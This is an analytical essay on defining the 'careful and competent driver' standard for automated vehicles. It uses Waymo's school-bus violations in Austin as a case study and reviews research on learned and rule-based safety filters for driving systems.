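If the standard is a competent driver, a company can't defend a mistake by showing that tired or careless people make it too, or by pointing to the six vehicles on East Oltorf Street. But it's still unclear how good this imaginary driver is.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, held separately for drivers and non-drivers. Some participants thought "careful and competent" described the top 5% of drivers, while one thought it described half of them. Another complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means".

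American carmakers make the same complaint more formally. Commenting on the UN text, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that the standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and asked for tests based on particular scenarios. Draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves the manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies the concept. Under this guidance, a company may model a reference driver, list good behaviours, or combine the two, and regulators should not presume that one approach is better. This flexibility is reasonable for a new technology, but it lets each company choose part of the standard it has to meet.

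For cars that keep themselves in lane, the Dutch vehicle authority interprets "a careful and competent driver" more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Such people exist, so someone could observe how they drive.

Even when people agree on which human driver to compare against, the result depends on where the comparison starts. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

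That is a strong result for reaction and braking. But "the same situation" seems to include the car's speed of 17 mph. With other children and a crossing guard nearby and an SUV blocking the view, a careful driver might have been doing 10 mph. The model compares two drivers from the moment the child appears, while much of what people mean by "careful" happens before that. NHTSA's investigation covers the more useful question of how the car is intended to behave in school zones.

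The largest gap is that the standard doesn't specify whether it applies to each manoeuvre or to the whole fleet. The UK government's approach is to test behaviours before it authorises a car and to expect good behaviour to produce good overall outcomes. It set no numerical target because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results. A fleet can have an excellent average and still have one recurring fault, and the phrase "competent driver" doesn't determine whether to judge the fleet by its average or by that fault.

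### Breaking a rule on purpose

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue that existing US law already covers most hard cases. They treat driving as a social contract and derive three rules, in order of priority: the car must keep its duty of care to every road user, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

Under this order, a car may leave its lane to avoid a cyclist as long as this doesn't breach its duty to someone else. American courts accept a defence of necessity in such cases. D'Amato and colleagues cite a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

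They are strict about everything else. Nothing in the traffic code justifies exceeding an absolute speed limit, even if human drivers do it routinely, so their car merges at 65. They also argue on democratic grounds that if automated cars obey the code exactly, a legislature can change how the cars drive by changing the code, which gives it more control than it has over human drivers.

The argument against strictness is that lawmakers wrote these rules for drivers who would use judgment. A car that never bends a rule may block a street for an hour because it is stuck behind a stopped van, or provoke the drivers behind it into doing something worse. Several rural drivers in the British workshops wanted automated cars to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, and worried that overly cautious cars would frustrate everyone else. Rural non-drivers wanted the cars to follow the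 Highway Code very closely and to break the law only to avoid an accident.

So the two sides agree about the cyclist but disagree about the van, where obeying causes only delay. Necessity probably doesn't excuse breaking the rule to avoid a delay. The traffic code itself might allow it, since the Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for most state laws, requires drivers to stay in their lane only "as nearly as practicable". Someone still has to decide whether staying in the lane is practicable when it means waiting ten minutes.

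In 2021, Julian De Freitas, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed that regulators test cars for this kind of common sense as part of testing them on road rules. They thought trolley dilemmas, in which a car must choose whom to kill, were of little use to engineers and lawyers. An examiner could instead put the car behind the van and see whether it waits indefinitely, pulls out without checking, or checks and then goes. British agencies have moved in this direction by adapting the framework that driving examiners use for people. Such a test is a good way to identify cars that drive very badly, but whether a car passes depends on how the examiner thinks it should handle the van.

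The workshops suggest that public opinion on acceptable driving depends heavily on how the standard is explained. Beforehand, 38% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated cars, and 45% weren't sure. Afterwards, 73% thought it was reasonable. Most participants considered the average driver too low a benchmark, and support grew once they understood the phrase to mean better than that. The sample was small and not representative, and few participants could have used the technology they were discussing.

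Popular approval also needs limits. D'Amato and colleagues note that when MIT researchers asked people online to choose victims in trolley-style crashes, Americans tended to sacrifice the elderly, the obese and people with criminal records. German law forbids cars from weighing human lives by personal characteristics, even if the public would approve.

A fleet also differs from a human driver in scale, which favours stricter rules. A police officer may overlook one driver edging over a solid line, but if a company's software permits it, thousands of cars will do it every day, including at corners the engineers never saw. People who would forgive the driver might therefore reasonably refuse to approve software that does the same.

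### Austin asks Waymo to stop

On November 20, 2025, the Austin school district sent Waymo a letter asking it to stay off the roads at school-bus times. Four days later, Topka (2025) asked in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo had done so or planned to.

Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating," according to the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed (WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025)). The violations continued, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets since August. Waymo had paid each one on time, which a district official took as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing. Atlanta's schools, which had recorded nine violations since May 2025, made a similar request.

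In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's vehicles encountered school buses thousands of times a week and that none of the disputed events had involved a collision. He was confident that "our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers".

Koopman wrote that the record was "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers and criticised the decision to keep operating. He pointed out that a person with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggested a points system that could force an automated fleet to suspend operations.

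When a court takes away someone's licence, it treats the offence as evidence about how that person will drive in future. A ticket to one self-driving car is likewise evidence about every other car running the same software, because they all have the same fault. Comparing Waymo's software with one person is still a little unfair, because the software drives as much as hundreds of people do.

### Ten times worse, or better?

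Koopman calls the tenfold figure a back-of-the-envelope analysis and gives no calculation, and neither does Peña's statement. A rough check is possible for Austin in autumn 2025, with some assumptions.

Waymo's vehicles averaged about 1.5 violations a week that autumn. All drivers in the district together make a little over 7,000 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If that is the total for a 36-week school year, it averages about 194 a week, and Waymo's share is about 0.8%.

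Next comes Waymo's share of the driving. Suppose it had 200 cars in Austin, each covering the fleet's average of about 650 miles a week, while human drivers in the district covered 150 million. (The 200 and the 150 million are guesses.) Waymo then did just under 0.09% of the driving, and its violation rate was about nine times the human one. That is close to Koopman's figure, but it moves a lot when the assumptions change:

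| Assumption | Waymo's violation rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| As above | 8.9 times |
| Half the human miles were on freeways, where buses don't load, so they don't count | 4.5 times |
| The 7,000 passes happened in 13 weeks, not 36 | 3.2 times |
| Human passes follow the statewide survey rate, with 400 buses | 0.7 times |

The last row uses the rate from TexEdNews' *Stopped Texas School Buses Were Illegally Passed an Average of 1.3 Times*, which is 1.3 passes per bus on one day in April 2024. The human figure comes from what bus drivers noticed and Waymo's from camera recordings, which weakens the row's finding that Waymo does better than people. At the survey rate, a district with 400 buses would have about 520 passes a day, while 7,000 a year works out to 39 a day, so the two figures can't measure the same thing. The other rows are fairer because they use the district's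 own count for both.

On this evidence, Waymo's cars were probably worse than human drivers around Austin's school buses that autumn. Ten times worse is at the top of the plausible range, and the claim that they were superior is hard to support without mixing the sources. Counts of how often both human drivers and Waymo's cars encountered stopped buses would settle the comparison. Waymo's violation rate may have fallen considerably since then.

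### Fewer injuries overall

The best reply to all this is a reader's comment under Koopman's article. The reader suggests that automated cars would be worth accepting if they led to far fewer deaths and injuries overall, even if they did worse in a few rare situations. The reader adds that nearly everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day.

Waymo's crash record supports the first half of that. Its latest figures cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts see limits in this kind of data, including that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out broken rules that don't lead to a crash, such as driving past a loading bus without hitting anyone.

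Still, the crash figures can be applied to the district's request. In those figures, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo does. If a third of the assumed Austin mileage falls within the bus hours, that is about 1.6 million miles over a school year. If all those passengers had taken human-driven cars instead, there would have been about five more injury crashes.

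The 54 illegal passes, at 1.5 a week, count on the other side. School Bus Fleet reports that five children in the United States died in 2025–26 after being struck while getting on or off a school bus. Even if illegal passing had caused all five deaths, that would be one death for every 7.7 million illegal passes, so 54 passes a year would cause about one death in 140,000 years. This estimate leaves out nonfatal injuries, and a Waymo's pass may be more or less dangerous than a person's. But if only injuries count, the reader's argument is much stronger.

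However, an attentive driver with a clean record could use the same arithmetic to justify passing any school bus that looked safe to pass, and the rule exists because people are bad at judging when that is. The arithmetic also offsets risks to some people with benefits to others. Passengers get most of the benefit of a safer ride, while the added risk from an illegal pass falls on children who didn't order the car. Participants in the British workshops agreed that a driver who breaks rules on the way isn't careful and competent just because the trip ends without incident.

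Waymo had options besides driving as before or parking the fleet for eight hours a day. Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in the cars during bus hours, or used the bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Either measure would have kept most of the safety benefit while the engineers worked on the fault.

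## Learning the constraint from labelled scenes

People can recognise a loading school bus without being able to define one, and engineers can train software to recognise unsafe scenes in a similar way. They collect scenes, have someone label each one as safe or unsafe, and train a program to find the boundary between the two groups, so nobody has to list predicates or exceptions. In LSRE, the system that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, a vision-language model labels the scenes.

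### From labels to warnings

LSRE trains a small classifier on drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, labelled according to safety rules stated in ordinary language. The classifier learns to give each compressed state z of the world model a score ℓ(z), which should be positive if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe.

During a drive, the world model updates its state ten times a second and predicts the next 50 states, which cover five seconds at that rate. LSRE then adds up the classifier's scores for the present state and the predicted ones:

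V = ℓ(z₀) + ℓ(z₁) + … + ℓ(z₅₀)

(This leaves out any discount on later states.) If the total is below zero, LSRE treats the situation as unsafe. At 35 mph a car covers about 257 feet in five seconds, slightly more than the 246 feet that road designers allow for stopping, so a warning at the full five-second range would leave room for ordinary braking.

LSRE keeps its previous output in the uncertain band between two thresholds, so that the output doesn't flicker between "safe" and "unsafe".

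### Ambulances, construction zones and school buses

Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE on emergency vehicles, construction zones and school buses, with 100 ten-second clips per category. They also tested variants of each situation for which the system had only 10 training clips. For comparison, they had the vision-language model judge frames directly. In the table, accuracy is the share of all frames judged correctly, and recall is the share of unsafe frames caught.

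| Scenes | LSRE accuracy | LSRE recall | Vision-language model accuracy | Vision-language model recall | Safe frames LSRE flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle, familiar | 85.66% | 98.64% | 91.80% | 84.07% | 25% |
| Construction zone, familiar | 89.54% | 91.61% | 93.49% | 90.36% | 15% |
| School bus, familiar | 93.32% | 93.08% | 97.14% | 96.71% | 6% |
| Emergency vehicle, few examples | 91.29% | 92.06% | 93.38% | 98.53% | 9% |
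| Construction zone, few examples | 72.57% | 76.90% | 79.40% | 74.36% | 33% |
| School bus, few examples | 79.88% | 93.14% | 81.69% | 96.24% | 29% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other figures. The paper includes a baseline that classifies every frame as safe, so that baseline's accuracy is the share of frames that were safe.

In familiar scenes, LSRE averaged 89.51% accuracy and 94.44% recall. It was less accurate than the vision-language model but caught more of the unsafe frames, which is a good result for such a small classifier. With few examples, it did much worse on construction zones, missing nearly a quarter of the unsafe frames and flagging a third of the safe ones. This matters on public roads, where a car will often meet a layout for which it has few close examples. Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes in 2026.

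Some of the flags behind the high 25% figure for familiar emergency-vehicle scenes may be early warnings. LSRE is designed to predict a hazard before it begins, and a flag raised a second early falls on a frame that is still labelled safe.

LSRE's first warning came an average of 1.48 seconds before the hand-marked start of the event for emergency vehicles, 3.27 seconds before it for construction zones and 2.79 seconds before it for school buses. The vision-language model's averages were 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45 seconds. The paper gives the model's overall average as 51.7 milliseconds, but the three category figures average about 251 milliseconds. LSRE's average lead time was therefore about ten times the model's, rather than the nearly fifty times implied by the printed average.

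Lead-time figures mean little without the false alarms, because a program that flagged every frame would catch every event with the longest possible lead. In one of the paper's examples, a car turns right at an intersection and comes upon a stopped school bus in its lane. LSRE's total starts to drop as the turn begins and crosses zero 3.7 seconds before the event. A side camera may have picked up the bus early, but if right turns in the training clips usually led to a bus, the system may have learned to treat the turn itself as a warning. Testing it on clips of the same turn with no bus would help show which explanation is right.

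LSRE's clearest advantage is speed. Its median time per decision was 9.44 milliseconds, against 2,917 milliseconds for the vision-language model. A car at 35 mph travels about six inches in 9.44 milliseconds and 150 feet in 2,917. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because LSRE ran on a local graphics processor while the larger model ran on a remote server, so the larger model's time includes network delay. But Cheng and colleagues give 200 to 800 milliseconds as typical for such models, and LSRE would still be at least 20 times faster than that.

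### Half an hour of ordinary driving

Cheng and colleagues measured false alarms by running LSRE on 30 minutes of simulated driving with no hazardous events. It flagged 0.98% of frames. At ten frames a second, that is about 176 of 18,000 frames, or nearly 18 seconds of false warnings in total.

The effect on passengers would depend on how the false alarms are grouped, which the paper doesn't report. If they came in one stretch, the car might slow down unnecessarily once. If each lasted a second, there would be one every minute and 42 seconds, which would annoy most passengers. A robotaxi driving ten hours a day would have almost six minutes of false alarms.

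The 0.98% false-alarm rate also depends on smoothing with the two thresholds. Without them, the rate was 8.29%, or about 1,490 frames. The frame test that produced the 94.44% recall did not use this smoothing, so the paper's two best figures describe different versions of the system. Smoothing that removes seven out of eight false alarms could also delay or remove some correct alarms.

False alarms matter more on the road than in the test clips because hazards are rarer there. In the familiar school-bus clips, 72% of frames were unsafe. If only one frame in a thousand were unsafe on real roads, and LSRE's recall and false-alarm rate stayed at 94.44% and 0.98%, only about one flagged frame in eleven would be a real hazard. An engineer could still use such a signal to make the car slow gently and check again, but could hardly use it to trigger emergency braking.

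LSRE's single risk score also doesn't specify how the car should respond, whether by stopping for a school bus, pulling over for an ambulance or changing lanes for a row of cones. Cheng and colleagues leave the response to future work, along with tests on real driving data.

### Why adding up scores is risky

The total V can be positive despite a short violation. Suppose the classifier gives 41 of the 51 states a score of +1 and the other ten a score of −2. The total is 41 − 20, or +21, so LSRE detects no violation. But ten states last a second, long enough for a car at 35 mph to drive the full length of a school bus.

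An earlier robotics method avoids this. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their system also scores the states of a world model, but combines the scores differently:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

Here z′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the robot's available actions. V is therefore the worst score along the best course the robot can still take. In the school-bus example, the minimum is −2, no matter how long the safe stretches before and after are. The maximum also identifies states from which failure is already unavoidable, such as a car travelling at 35 mph when a bus 60 feet ahead switches on its red lights.

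The minimum has its own weakness, because a single negative score is enough to trigger it. If the classifier wrongly and independently gave 1% of safe states a negative score, a run of 51 safe states would contain at least one error about 40% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because errors in neighbouring states tend to occur together. Even so, an engineer who replaced LSRE's sum with a minimum would probably need a better classifier.

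The training formula in the paper has a more basic problem. A classifier learns by reducing a "loss", a number that measures how wrong its scores are. Nakamura and colleagues use a loss with two parts:

loss = average over safe states of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over unsafe states of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

The first part pushes the scores of safe states above a small margin δ, and the second pushes those of unsafe states below −δ. Cheng and colleagues print a single term instead, which can do both only if the label flips the sign of the score for one of the two classes, as labels of −1 and 1 do. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses labels like these for its robots. But Cheng and colleagues define their label as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a score by 0 removes it from the formula, so the classifier would learn nothing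 from the safe frames.

LSRE clearly learned to separate safe frames from unsafe ones, so its software presumably uses different labels from those in the paper. Anyone rebuilding the system from the paper would have to guess which labels the software uses.

### What the compressed state leaves out

A classifier that takes a world model's internal state as input can use only the information that the state contains. The lamps on a distant school bus take up a few pixels, and a model trained to predict the overall view can have low error without encoding them. If two scenes differ only in whether the lamps are on, and the model compresses both to the same state, the classifier must give them the same score.

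In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this loss. They group similar pairs of states and actions into cells, then calculate the fraction of safe examples that share a cell with at least one unsafe example, which they call the overlap. They proved that a filter that makes one decision per cell cannot reject every unsafe action without also rejecting at least this fraction of the safe ones. If 120 of 1,000 safe recorded actions fall in cells with unsafe ones, the overlap is 12%, and such a filter must reject those 120.

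A real classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so 12% isn't a strict limit. But if a safe and an unsafe scene have identical compressed states, no classifier can separate them.

They tested three designs on a simulated task in which a ball has to get past a block. In the first, the classifier uses the state of an ordinary world model. In the second, the safety labels also help to train the world model. The third uses a separate encoder, which takes the camera image as input and is trained only on the safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the ball reach the most goals. For a car, this suggests using a separate detector for school-bus lamps instead of relying on a general summary of the street to preserve them, although the simulated task is much simpler than driving on East Oltorf Street.

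The same paper indicates how many examples a safety claim needs. Its method, conformal calibration, sets the alarm threshold using hazards that were not in the classifier's training data. To keep the chance of missing a new hazard to at most δ, an engineer needs at least 1/δ − 1 of these hazards. A 1% limit requires 99 hazards, and the one the classifier scores as safest sets the threshold. With only 10, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is about 9%.

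Frames from the same clip are too alike to count as separate hazards, so the sample size is the number of clips. LSRE's 100 clips per category would just about support a 1% claim if none of them had been used for training. The guarantee also holds only if new hazards come from the same mix as the old ones, and there is no reason to expect that of the hazards a construction crew creates.

Prediction adds another source of error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* warns that a world model can "hallucinate" in unfamiliar situations. LSRE depends on 50 predicted states, so in an unfamiliar construction zone the classifier might correctly score a future that won't happen.

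### Reading the scene in words

Some researchers keep a language-aware model running during the drive, so they can change a constraint by changing a sentence. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a robot safety filter that takes its constraint in words. It reduced violations in tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, and partly transferred to constraints that were not in its training data, as long as they belonged to a family that was.

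However, the results can depend too much on the choice of words. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, to detect hazards in about 200 dashcam videos. For construction zones, comparing each frame with "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" worked best. The score fell by 45.7% when they used "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" instead, although a human driver would see little difference between the two pairs.

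CLIP did even worse on emergency scenes. The periods it flagged barely overlapped with those when the hazard was present, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Greer and colleagues think this is partly because the model processes one frame at a time, so it can't distinguish a flashing light from one that is off. The school-bus formula dealt with the same problem by using the previous two seconds.

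They also fed a learned planner general image summaries from CLIP and a similar model, which capture roughly what kind of scene it is but not where the cones are. This made the planner worse. Its average position error three seconds ahead rose from 1.42 to 2.01, and human experts rated it lower in every reported category, including construction zones.

Short instructions worked better, but mainly by preventing extreme errors. Greer and colleagues gave a language-based planner instructions such as "stop at the kerb before the crosswalk". Without them, the planner sometimes produced paths that ran far off the road, and the instructions largely stopped this. After the researchers removed about 20 of the worst scenes, the best-worded instruction for each scene cut the average error by only 5.1%, and instructions of average quality increased it slightly.

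Greer and colleagues also warn that such instructions can make a car overcautious. If its planner gives too much weight to "stop" or "wait", the car may hesitate when it should go, get hit from behind or block an intersection. They don't measure how often this happens, but fire crews in San Francisco have encountered similar behaviour.

### Finding the right law for the scene

A model can also use the text of the law directly during a drive. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes a system that searches regional laws, manuals and past cases for rules that fit the car's surroundings, though choosing the right rules is difficult.

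*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a fairly small language model which of 227 scene tags, such as "T-intersection", belonged to each. With no extra training, the model found nearly all the right tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. It often added a crosswalk tag to provisions that mentioned traffic lights, presumably because the two tend to appear together on real streets.

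The researchers then trained a short prompt for each tag on hand-annotated matches. The share of correct tags rose to 76% with almost no loss of coverage, and F1, which combines the two measures, rose from 0.304 to 0.804. A program then retrieves a provision if all of its tags are present in the scene. This last step is an ordinary written condition, so the method still depends on the kind of explicit encoding it was meant to replace, although a model now assigns the tags.

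The untrained model also did well on driving-licence exam questions when their wording was close to the law's, but it was poor at working out what a driver must do in a described scene.

The team later installed the system as a monitor in 20 automated vehicles at a competition in China, with virtual traffic added to real roads. More than half of the vehicles failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, and 85% broke rules about lane markings. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The researchers suspect that many of the driving systems store an ambulance as a box with a position and speed, and don't record its legal priority.

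Conflicts between rules make the task harder still. *DriveCombo* tested 14 models on questions that progressed from single rules to rules that contradict each other. Accuracy fell as rules were combined, most sharply when they conflicted. On a sample of the questions, 30 human drivers scored above 98%. The models included versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 that are now more than a year old, so current ones may well do better. Training on the questions also brought large improvements, which suggests that a shortage of examples was part of the problem.

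### Putting explicit limits on a learned driver

A company can let a learned model drive and use a few explicit written rules to correct it.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds such a guard to an existing learned driving model without retraining the model. The guard has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. Each rule sets a limit on braking, throttle or steering. If the model's command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies all the limits. For example, if the model's command is to accelerate but the red-light rule requires at least gentle braking, the car brakes gently and the steering command stays the same.

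They tested the guard on 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and type of hazard, but one uses familiar objects and layouts while the other changes them.

| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
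| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The learned driver performed much worse when the objects looked different, and the guard recovered almost half of the lost performance. In one scene, the driver accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road. The guard stopped the car because radar detected something solid.

Because the guard can only slow the car, the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The guard also can't find a better path. When the planner steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car there.

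These results are encouraging for geometric safety but are less relevant to semantic constraints. Radar can detect a wall that the cameras misread, but it can't determine what a stop arm means. The red-light and pedestrian rules are the closest to semantic constraints, and both rely on the learned model to recognise the light or the pedestrian. None of the five rules would make the car wait beside a loading school bus in an otherwise empty street.

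Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used written rules earlier, during training. They encoded parts of the UK Highway Code on suitable speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. A driving model first learned to imitate an automated expert from about 20,000 simulated images. It then tried out small variations on its own actions and received a reward for each one:

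reward = average rule score − squared difference from the expert's action

An action scores +1 for each rule it satisfies and −1 for each rule it breaks. The total score is the average over the rules that apply, plus a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied.

The second stage raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. With imitation alone, the model had failed to slow down in every test frame where it should have given way, but after the second stage the best version slowed down every time. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. The expert had sometimes driven too fast for ice, and the model had copied it. A company that trains its cars on recorded human driving should expect the same problem around school buses, since some drivers in the recordings will go straight past them.

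The perfect score for giving way should be treated with some caution, partly because the test checks whether the car begins to slow down, not whether it stops. The best version also braked more in general. It braked in 38.7% of cases when driving straight, compared with about 30% for the other two versions trained with rules. It is also unclear whether the giving-way rule itself taught the model to give way. When the researchers removed any one of the three rules from the reward, violations of the giving-way rule rose from zero to between 4.4% and 6.1%, even if that rule was still included. They checked only predicted actions on recorded scenes, so the test did not cover how the model would handle situations created by its own driving.

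The rules also depended on another vision-language model to identify what was in the scene, such as a pedestrian waiting to cross. If the model missed the pedestrian, the giving-way rule did not apply, so failing to give way did not count as a violation.

### Who writes the labels

Each of these systems learns something that would be very hard to program by hand, but people still make important decisions about the constraint, though at different places in each system.

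| Work | What the system learns | What people decide | What supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The boundary between safe and unsafe states | The rules given to the labelling model, the start of each event, the two thresholds | A vision-language model in training |
| *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* | Which tags fit a provision | The 227 tags and the correct matches | Tags describing the scene |
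| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | How to drive | Five rules and their safety margins | Learned detectors and radar |
| Dagda and colleagues | How to drive within three rules | The rules and their numerical limits | A vision-language model |

People still have to make these decisions when a program reads the rules. For *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas wrote a program that searched 16 American and Australian driving handbooks for sentences containing words such as "if". It extracted 709 rules, and the researchers then checked them by hand and refined some of them. One sentence warns that wind can make a vehicle towing a trailer jackknife. It has the form of a rule but doesn't require the driver to do anything.

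LSRE's classifier seems to learn some types of mistakes from the vision-language model that labels its scenes, but not others. In familiar emergency-vehicle scenes, the vision-language model missed 16% of unsafe frames but LSRE missed only 1.4%, perhaps because scattered errors cancel out over many examples. In the school-bus scenes, which had few examples, the vision-language model wrongly flagged about 28% of safe frames and LSRE wrongly flagged 29%. The close match may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the vision-language model made the same mistake repeatedly and the classifier learned it as the rule.

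Having people check some of the labels would catch many repeated mistakes. But the check would have to include scenes chosen for their difficulty, since a random sample of bus clips will mostly contain ordinary buses.

Learning is still an advance in recognition. Nobody could write conditions on pixels that identify every school bus with its lights on, but a trained model can do this quite well. The parts of the rule that aren't visible remain difficult, such as California's exemption for oncoming drivers on four-lane streets, because LSRE has no direct way to tell whether the car is in Texas or California.

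Retraining for California would take little computer time. Labelling one frame in ten of 100 ten-second clips takes 1,000 queries, or about 49 minutes at the speed Cheng and colleagues measured. But someone would first have to specify the exemption for the labelling model, which is the same condition a programmer would add to the formula. A lawyer can check the new line of the formula by reading it, but to check the classifier, an engineer has to test it on clips with medians, turn lanes and different numbers of lanes, and somebody has to supply the correct answer for each clip.

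Some clips would be at least as hard to label as the rule was to write. For the broken-down school bus with its red lights stuck on, the labeller still has to decide whether the cars behind may ever pass it, and rewatching the clip won't settle that.
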